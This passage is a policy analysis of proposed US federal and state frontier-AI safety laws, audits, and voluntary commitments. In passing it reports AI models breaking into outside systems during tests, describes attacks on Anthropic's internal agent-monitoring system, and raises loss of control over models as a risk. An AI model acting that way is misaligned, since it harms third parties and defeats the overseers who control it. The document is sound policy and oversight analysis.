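The three current bills lack that caution and would let the government keep a model off the market. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Schiff followed with the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, by Jacobs, the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

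The table below compares the bills, drawing on MeriTalk for the first, the sponsors' announcement for the SAFE AI Act, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) for the second and third. A dash means these sources give no detail on that point.

| | American AI Security Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must submit | Developers of "covered foundation models", under rules from the Commerce Department | Developers of advanced AI models | Developers of frontier models |
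| Who tests | The NSA | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What they test | Help with serious cyber threats and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | — | Whether models meet safety standards set by the government |
| Deadline for the review | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 days | — | — |
| What can stop a release | NSA recommendations that the developer has not carried out | Lack of approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department | A decision by the commerce secretary that the model is too dangerous |
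| Appeal | — | — | "Due process", in the sponsors' words |
| Penalties | — | — | Civil penalties, and liability for unintended actions against third parties |
| Start date | — | — | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| Internal deployment | Review comes before first release, and before deployment of a substantially modified model | Approval comes before release | Tests come before internal as well as external deployment |

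The MONITOR Act is the clearest case of licensing. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The administration would reject that description, since its June order disclaims any power to license. Yet in the same month it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A company treated this way might prefer a statute that set out what officials could demand and when they had to decide. But without tight limits on the grounds for refusal or the time allowed for a decision, the MONITOR Act would give companies little more certainty than they had in June.

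Schiff's MONITOR Act also departs from the argument for government testers, because it relies on independent organisations. So does the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government staff inside the companies. The same disagreement has run through the Senate talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Klobuchar insisted any agreement make developers test their models with government experts.

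Private testers could probably expand faster than a federal agency, but Gottheimer's point about clearances is a reason not to rely on them to test for weapons risks. The work could be split, with the NSA or CAISI testing for cyberattack and weapons risks, on which they hold information that others lack, and independent organisations testing how well developers keep control of their models.

The SAFE AI Act would intervene most in a company's internal work. Its evaluators would see a model before the developer's own staff could use it in their work, which addresses the coalition's complaint about internal deployment. CAISI could also limit how fast developers' models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would regulate how companies develop AI, and someone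 who favours examining finished models need not accept it.

The draft's weakness is its timetable. If Congress passed it on 1 July 2027, most of its measures would take effect in January 2029. Until then, the commerce secretary could stop a dangerous model but would still depend largely on voluntary agreements to learn that it was dangerous. It would be better to bring the duty to submit models into force first, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill tried to do with its 90-day start, and to allow more time for the standards.

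None of the bills is close to passing. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but lawmakers still don't agree on what the core of a law should be or whether it should override state laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Two of the three bills would let states keep stronger rules, and the third, the American AI Security Act, has drawn no public dispute on the point. Trump, who wrote in September that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", could veto any bill Congress passes.

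### A new Meta model under the American AI Security Act

Gottheimer's bill has the most definite timetable, so it is the easiest to apply to an example. Suppose the bill is law, the Commerce Department has written its rules, and Meta has finished a closed successor to Muse Wonder Full that those rules cover. Meta still has no agreement with CAISI.

On 1 March Meta gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Meta is not yet allowed to release the model. Meta has no voluntary agreement with CAISI, but the law now applies to the model anyway.

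From then until 31 March, the NSA examines whether the model could enable a serious cyberattack or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. It could start with Meta's own results. Meta relied on safeguards to lower its risk rating for the Wonder models, so the NSA would want to know whether the new model's safeguards can withstand skilled attackers. According to New Jersey 101.5, the bill gives the agency full access, which should let it test the model without the safeguards too.

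If the NSA finishes on 31 March and has nothing to recommend, Meta can release the model. If the agency instead recommends a stricter filter on questions about dangerous viruses, Meta generally has to add it before release. If its engineers need ten days to do that, the model comes out on 10 April.

If the agency decides on 31 March that it needs more time, it can extend the review once, to 30 April. If it has not finished by then, Meta may release the model on 1 May.

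The NSA can therefore hold up a release for at most 60 days by being slow, but a demanding recommendation could delay it much longer. Adding a filter takes days, but retraining a model to remove dangerous knowledge could take months, and MeriTalk's account describes no limit on what the NSA may recommend. A recommendation that a company must carry out before release is a condition of approval. This makes the bill closer to licensing than to a plain duty to be tested, and the bill needs a clear way for Meta to challenge a recommendation it considers unreasonable.

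The reviews would also recur, because the duty applies again after any substantial modification. Between April and October 2026, Meta released new closed models about every three months. If each release had needed a review, the NSA would have been examining a Meta model for one to two months out of every three. At the industry-wide pace that Chilson described, extending every review would double the number of models under review at any time, from about two to about four.

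The rule on missed deadlines protects Meta from an agency that never answers, but it also means that more models would go out unexamined as the NSA fell behind. Reversing the rule would make every developer wait for an understaffed agency. The bill's choice seems right for closed models, since the NSA can complete its tests in May and Meta can still add a filter or withdraw the model. It would be a mistake for a successor to Muse Spark Open, where the law should require a finished review before Meta publishes the weights. Congress should give the agency enough staff to complete that review on time.

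## The case for binding safety duties without government approval

Under Gottheimer's bill, Meta could spend two months waiting for the NSA before releasing a model. Supporters of a third approach would avoid that wait by letting each company choose its own release dates. Their law would give every large developer safety duties, with or without a CAISI agreement, and punish any that neglected them. Officials could restrict a model only after finding that it posed a specific danger.

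Unlike the administration's policy, binding safety duties would apply to developers that decline to volunteer. They would also address much of Sacks's worry about censorship, because officials would have less power to demand changes to a model's output if its release didn't require their approval. Three states have passed laws of this kind, and several proposals in Congress build on them.

### California, New York and Illinois

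California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July.

The main duty in all three laws is to publish a "frontier AI framework", in which a developer explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it does to reduce them. The developer largely decides what goes into the framework but must then follow it, so a policy like Meta's becomes enforceable. Developers must also report on each new frontier model. In Illinois, the report covers the model's intended uses, the results of risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them, according to Crowell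 & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

The table compares the laws. New York's penalties and reporting deadline come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois penalty comes from Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, and the Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

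| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same | Same |
| By the time of release | Framework and a report on the new model | Same | Same |
| After release | Incident reports to the state, usually within 15 days | Incident reports to the state within 72 hours | Incident reports to the state, and an independent audit every year |
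| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million per violation |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties a year later |

Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, and a model as capable as Muse Wonder Full almost certainly took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so Meta has the full set of duties in each state. In California it must already publish a framework and update it every year, send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers (ZwillGen, 2025). Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and its reports on Muse Spark are the kind of documents the law requires. From January 2027 Meta must also file disclosures in New York and Illinois and meet New York's 72-hour deadline. From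 2028 it must hire an outside auditor every year under Illinois law.

None of this requires Meta to show a model to CAISI or any state official before releasing it. When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, California law required a report on the model by the time of release, but did not require Meta to delay the release so that anyone could read the report first. The fines are also small for Meta, which has annual revenue above $160 billion and takes in $3 million in less than ten minutes.

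Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. An earlier version of California's bill would have required an annual audit, according to LegiPlex, but lawmakers removed the requirement before passing it.

The White House has opposed binding safety duties even when they don't involve government approval. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a similar law this year that would have required published safety plans and incident reports. In February the administration told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state senate. The administration may have softened since then. The accord it arranged in September includes outside audits, and Sacks now says he would accept some rules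 on auditing.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed federal version, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It uses the same computing threshold as the states. Its strictest rules apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Meta almost certainly meets both conditions.

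Such a company would have to publish a framework that met federal minimum requirements, hire a compliance auditor every year and report on each new model by the time it was released. It would also have to tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours and report the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The company would face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued.

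The FRONTIER Act also defines incidents more broadly than California law does. California counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The bill has no such condition, so Meta might have had to report that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's system during a test. But the bill does not define loss of control, so Meta could dispute whether a badly configured test qualified.

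The largest addition to the state laws is a second outside examiner, the independent verification organisation, which the Commerce Department would license. It would judge whether Meta's framework and safeguards were good enough, and would report at least every six months. A compliance auditor checks only whether Meta followed its own framework, so Meta could pass with a weak one.

The approval standard would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to make that comparison, so two competent examiners could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, made a related point at a panel on 1 December. He said lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization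 (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

An examiner that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The secretary could then suspend the model's release, its internal use or even its development. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the limits on this power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million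 per violation per day.

The verification scheme would be slow to start. Suppose Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027 and the department licensed the first organisation on 1 March 2028. Meta would have until 1 March 2029 to hire a licensed organisation, and the first report might not arrive until that September. Until then the secretary could issue emergency orders but would have to rely on Meta's own reports, its compliance auditor and whatever CAISI learned through voluntary cooperation.

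As introduced, the bill would also have displaced the core of all three state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called an earlier draft, which had broader pre-emption, the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative" because of its effect on state laws. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve stronger state laws, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan may therefore have to choose between preserving Illinois's audit and keeping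 Obernolte as her Republican co-author.

### A kill switch, and a judge's order

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut a system down. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company could ask the department to reconsider an order but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the order would stand. Fines for defying an order would reach $20 million a day.

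The bill might not have applied to the breach at Hugging Face, even though Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that breach. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in an internal test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The same is true of the Muse Spark 1.1 incident. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", and the government could argue that a test is no longer in one once the model has reached the internet. It would be simpler for Congress to drop the exemption whenever a test harms an outsider.

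Meta might also fall outside the bill's scope. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, but only if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Meta offers much of its AI free in advertising-funded apps, and it would be hard to work out how much of the advertising income came from a particular model. An off switch at Meta's data centres also wouldn't stop the copies of Muse Spark Open that run on other people's computers.

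Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, sets out duties similar to those in the FRONTIER Act but makes it harder for the government to stop a model. The draft follows a framework that Anthropic published in June, with rules for developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Meta, which spends far more than that, would have to test its models for serious risks, publish safety plans and model reports, and admit evaluators registered with the Commerce Department.

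An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to report it. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, because no agency could suspend it on its own. The judge could act only if a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable, imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries.

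Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. But the test concerns future harm, so a judge could suspend a model that had not yet hurt anyone. The list omits chemical weapons, which is a more serious gap, since both the FRONTIER Act and Meta's own framework cover them.

Anthropic has its own reasons to want a judge involved. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls kept two Anthropic models off the market for more than two weeks in June. A judge would protect developers from officials who act on weak evidence, but might delay the response to a real emergency by days unless the law set a short deadline for a ruling.

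### Who audits, and who pays

Most outside examiners have tested models without entering the company, so they learn little about how its staff use and control the models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* for embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei has proposed, who can read the logs of AI agents, interview staff, and check whether the agents can get around the company's controls.

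METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. This time the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

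The work at Anthropic is good evidence that outsiders can find faults a capable company has missed. The work at OpenAI suggests that a legal right to an audit would achieve little without a right to the necessary access. Both companies let the evaluators in voluntarily, so we can't infer much from either case about how an auditor would fare at an unwilling company.

The developer would normally pay for the audit, and critics expect auditors to go easy on a client they hope to keep. A well-known example from financial auditing is Arthur Andersen, which earned fees from Enron for both auditing and consulting and approved accounts that hid the company's debts. Fiefia told the December panel that Utah lawmakers were still considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors.

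The FRONTIER Act only partly addresses this for compliance auditors. A developer could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, and it could not make payment depend on the result. Anthropic's draft has a similar rule on payment, according to Business Today. None of these rules would prevent Meta from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

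The safeguards for verification organisations are stronger. These organisations would send their reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften a bad finding. The department could order another assessment to check the results. It would also have to revoke an organisation's licence if models the organisation had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the organisation had identified the fault and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. Organisations would therefore have a strong reason to report faults in writing, and perhaps to recommend more changes than a model needs. However, the bill would protect licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless one would have little to lose except its licence.

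Charnock and colleagues would also let evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control of them. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing. Congress could go further by having the Commerce Department choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers. That would remove most of the auditor's incentive to please the developer, and it seems worth the extra administration with so few companies to audit. There is still little direct evidence on how AI auditors behave when their clients choose them. The auditors that the accord's signatories are due to hire this month may provide some, well before the first audits in Illinois.

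### When the report comes after the release

People who favour mandatory review also object that most of these duties produce documents, which cannot undo a release. This is partly answered by the fact that much of the work would happen before a release. Meta would have to assess a model under its framework before deciding to release it. A verification organisation would also examine Meta's internal use of models throughout the year, and might notice a problem months before a 30-day review would have begun.

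Some dangers would still be found only after release. Suppose Meta releases a closed model on 1 March, and on 10 March its verification organisation decides that an earlier favourable assessment no longer holds. Under the FRONTIER Act, the organisation would have to report this by 17 March. Meta would then have a week to say what it would do, and the organisation another week to say whether that was enough. If the danger was imminent, the secretary would hear of it by 13 March and could suspend the model at once. The suspension would stop most further use, but attackers might already have had access to the model for nearly two weeks. That is a real disadvantage compared with a review that found the fault in February.

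The objection is right about open weights. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of a model's weights as a change that requires a new assessment, but Meta would do that assessment itself and could publish the results with the weights. An emergency order a week later would bind Meta and anyone knowingly acting in concert with it, but probably not the strangers who had already downloaded the model. Congress could fix this without licensing by requiring the verification organisation's report to reach the Commerce Department 30 days before the weights became public. If the danger was great enough, the secretary could then use the emergency power before the release. Otherwise, Meta could publish as planned.

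### Liability

Congress could also make it easier for victims to sue. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, and Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act. Both bills would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Hugging Face and the company that Muse Spark 1.1 broke into suffered far less than $1 billion in damage, so an emergency power would have done little for them, but a right to sue might have helped. The New York and Illinois laws don't give private citizens that right.

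Liability would work best alongside the other duties, because incident reports and audits create evidence that victims could use in court. If Meta ignored an auditor's warning about a fault, it would struggle to persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

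## Whether voluntary agreements are kept, and why some firms stay out

Congress would have less reason to impose any of these duties if developers volunteered for review and then kept their promises. Five large developers have joined CAISI's programme though no law requires it, but Meta has not. Whether companies have kept similar promises, in AI and in industries with a longer record, is some evidence of how reliable those five agreements are. Meta's decision to join depends on what it gains by staying out.

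### The advantage of staying out

An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive to stay out. Two developers of similar strength are each deciding whether to accept government review. Review takes up engineers' time and may delay a launch, but it also makes the public more willing to trust the industry. If both firms accept, each gains 3 points. If neither accepts, each gets 0. If only one accepts, it loses 2 points, while its rival gains 5 by reaching the market first and still enjoying some of the public's trust.

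| | B accepts review | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts review | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
| A stays out | A gets 5, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B accepts review, A gets 3 by accepting and 5 by staying out. If B stays out, A gets −2 by accepting and 0 by staying out. A does better by 2 points by staying out either way, and B faces the same choice. Both firms therefore stay out and get 0, although each would get 3 if both accepted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call a firm that profits from others' restraint a free rider. Jennifer Nash noted a similar problem in trade associations, whose lobbying also benefits firms that never join.

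Any penalty above 2 points for staying out changes the outcome. With a penalty of 2.5, if B joins, A gets 2.5 by staying out and 3 by joining. If B stays out, A gets −2.5 by staying out and −2 by joining. A reward of 2.5 for joining, such as government contracts or a better reputation, works equally well. A would then get 5.5 by joining and 5 by staying out if B joins, or 0.5 and 0 if B stays out. But the government has to provide the contracts to every firm that joins, whereas it never has to collect the penalty if every firm joins.

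The penalty has to be large compared with what a firm gains by refusing. Suppose a developer gains $200 million from a month's lead over its rivals. At $1 million a day, the minimum penalty in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would take 200 days to cancel that gain.

The result also depends on review hurting a firm that accepts it alone. If that firm got 1 point instead of −2, and its rival got 2 instead of 5, accepting would be better whatever the other firm did, so both would join even with no penalty for refusing. If the rival got 2 but the lone volunteer still got −2, each firm would want to join only if it expected the other to, and a believable promise might be enough.

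Another assumption is that the firms choose only once. They release new models every few months, so they can respond to each other. Suppose each firm accepts review until the other refuses, then refuses from then on, and that a point in the next round is worth a fraction *d* of a point today. Accepting every time is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + ... = 3/(1 − *d*). Refusing brings 5 now and nothing later, so accepting is better whenever *d* is above 0.4. Firms that expect to compete for years could cooperate without a penalty for refusing, but a firm that thought the next model would decide the race would have little reason to.

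The game also treats accepting review as a single act everyone can see. A real company could sign an agreement and then hand over its models late, or hand over only some of them. This problem is known as moral hazard. Lenox (2004) discusses it in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, along with adverse selection, in which poor performers join a scheme to improve their image. Signing an agreement is therefore weak evidence that a company is careful, so one has to look at what the company did afterwards.

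### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had let outsiders attack its models to find flaws. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

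The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta and Amazon scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Their average was either 17% or 23%, depending on whether the software company Palantir scored 0% or 100%, since the study reports both. Meta scored 0%. The next weakest area, at 34%, was rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

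The promise closest to pre-release screening was to share information with governments. Wang and colleagues gave credit for this only to OpenAI and Anthropic, for their agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Meta said it had met the commitment by publishing material about its models, but they counted only sharing that went beyond what was public.

The 53% average is an imprecise measure of how well companies kept their promises. Scores depended on public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, so a company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it would score 0% on that commitment. Other scores were too generous. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they made neither. Some promises, such as "protecting children", were so vague that almost any effort could count.

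The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the White House commitments mostly described what careful companies were already doing.

### The Seoul commitments and the 2026 scores

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. According to the law firm Freshfields, each signatory promised to publish, before a summit in France in early 2025, a safety framework that set the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

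Twenty companies eventually signed. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, shows 12 with published frameworks and six without. The other two are IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies as having broken the promise, presumably including those two. By that count, 60% of signatories kept it. Meta and all five of CAISI's partners kept it, which suggests that large developers keep a promise when anyone can check whether they have.

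The frameworks that companies published were often thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Meta came fourth, at 21%. Meta was the best at describing how a catastrophe might happen, but it scored 0% for internal audit and 10% for external audit. A company that copied the best practice in each area from its competitors would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the weakness.

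These scores measure documents against a demanding ideal, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. Meta has since replaced the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored.

Companies can weaken voluntary commitments when they become inconvenient. In its February 2025 framework, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give them access to some information. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if a model became too dangerous, and published a long explanation. This kind of promise is especially hard to keep because a company that pauses alone is like the firm that gets −2 in the game.

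The most recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine companies in July. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the grades to put pressure on companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Meta still rose from sixth place to fourth.

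The table shows how Meta and CAISI's five partners did in the three assessments.

| | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
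| Meta | 67% | 21% | Fourth of nine |

xAI joined CAISI's programme in May and received a failing grade two months later, while Meta had no agreement and ranked three places higher. An agreement with CAISI tells us that a developer gives the government access to its models. It tells us little about how careful the developer is in other respects, and a law that excused every company with an agreement from further duties would be a mistake.

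### Chemical companies and toxic releases

AI pledges are only a few years old, and nobody has a good measure of the harm they are supposed to prevent. Researchers know more about pollution, because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987.

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that its members had to adopt. Members set their own targets and graded their own progress. The programme did not require outside checks, and when King and Lenox studied its results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any member for falling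 short.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of business. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half, but members improved no faster than non-members. In the main analysis members improved more slowly, though the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for lasting differences between firms. Members also started out dirtier than other firms in the same business, which is consistent with some having joined to protect their reputations.

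The later *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reached a harsher conclusion. It examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Firms that join a scheme may differ from others in ways that also affect pollution, so the study used facts that helped predict membership, such as whether a firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. The estimated increase is surprisingly large, and it depends on those facts having no other link to pollution. But neither study gives any reason to think that the early programme reduced emissions.

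The EPA's own voluntary 33/50 Program has a more mixed record. In 1991 the agency began writing to chief executives, asking them to help cut releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or dropping out, and the main reward for taking part was good publicity. The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% target a year early.

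The releases might have fallen without the 33/50 program. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined. Some facilities had also made their own commitments, but Vidovic and Khanna found no link between those commitments and the fall in releases. Their method would miss any effect that a chief executive's promise had on all of a company's plants at once. However, in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) found that participating facilities cut their releases significantly faster than others.

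Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) wrote that researchers in the wider debate argued "with equal conviction" for opposite conclusions. The 33/50 Program may have helped somewhat. It had a numerical target and emissions data that companies were legally required to report, whereas Responsible Care had no common target.

### Whether the threat of a law helps

Companies seem to join voluntary schemes partly to avoid tougher treatment by regulators. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that public recognition and the hope of avoiding costs under mandatory rules gave chemical firms strong reasons to take part. Other research reviewed by Vidovic and Khanna found that plants were more likely to join if inspectors had visited them often or regulators had penalised them under the Clean Air Act. This was despite the EPA's promise that participation would be "enforcement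 neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008).

It is harder to show that a threat makes companies behave better after they join. A threat to regulate the whole industry should make non-members improve too, so comparing members with non-members would miss much of its effect. Something like this may have happened in the chemical industry with Responsible Care. After 1990, the yearly fall in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Meta has had some of the same attention since June.

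The best example of a threat that worked comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. This is a single industry, with few companies and little competition between them, so the threat may not fully explain the institute's success. King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that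 the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

The nuclear regulator already had the power to close a plant, whereas AI developers face only the possibility that Congress will pass a law, and each can free ride by leaving the others to head it off. Suppose a law would leave each developer 10 units worse off, and staying out of a voluntary scheme gains a developer 2 units. If one company's refusal makes the law 10 percentage points more likely, its expected loss is 1 unit, so it stays out. If its refusal makes the law 30 percentage points more likely, its expected loss is 3 units, so it joins. One refusal would hardly matter among 1,500 chemical firms, but the last holdout among six AI developers can become the main argument for a law. A threat from Congress should therefore influence Meta more than it would influence a small chemical company, but only if Meta thinks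 a bill could survive a presidential veto.

### How far this applies to CAISI's agreements

CAISI's staff test the models, so a developer that signed an agreement and then handed over nothing could not hide this from the government. Chemical companies in Responsible Care graded themselves, so the evidence from that program applies less to CAISI's agreements than to company safety frameworks, where the developer writes the rules and judges whether it has followed them. The White House accord falls in between, because outside auditors will check the companies that hire them. Responsible Care similarly began to require independent certification in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

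The small number of AI developers should also make cooperation easier. King and Lenox found that large firms with well-known names joined Responsible Care more often, as did firms that made most of their money from chemicals. Meta is large and well known, but it makes most of its money from advertising, so a loss of trust in AI might hurt it less than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic. This can't be the whole explanation, because Google and Microsoft also have large businesses outside AI, and both joined.

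Meta has not publicly explained why it has no agreement. One possible reason is that Meta could not fix its open-weight models after release, so a bad finding could hurt it more than it would hurt a competitor that releases only closed models. Meta could still offer CAISI its closed models.

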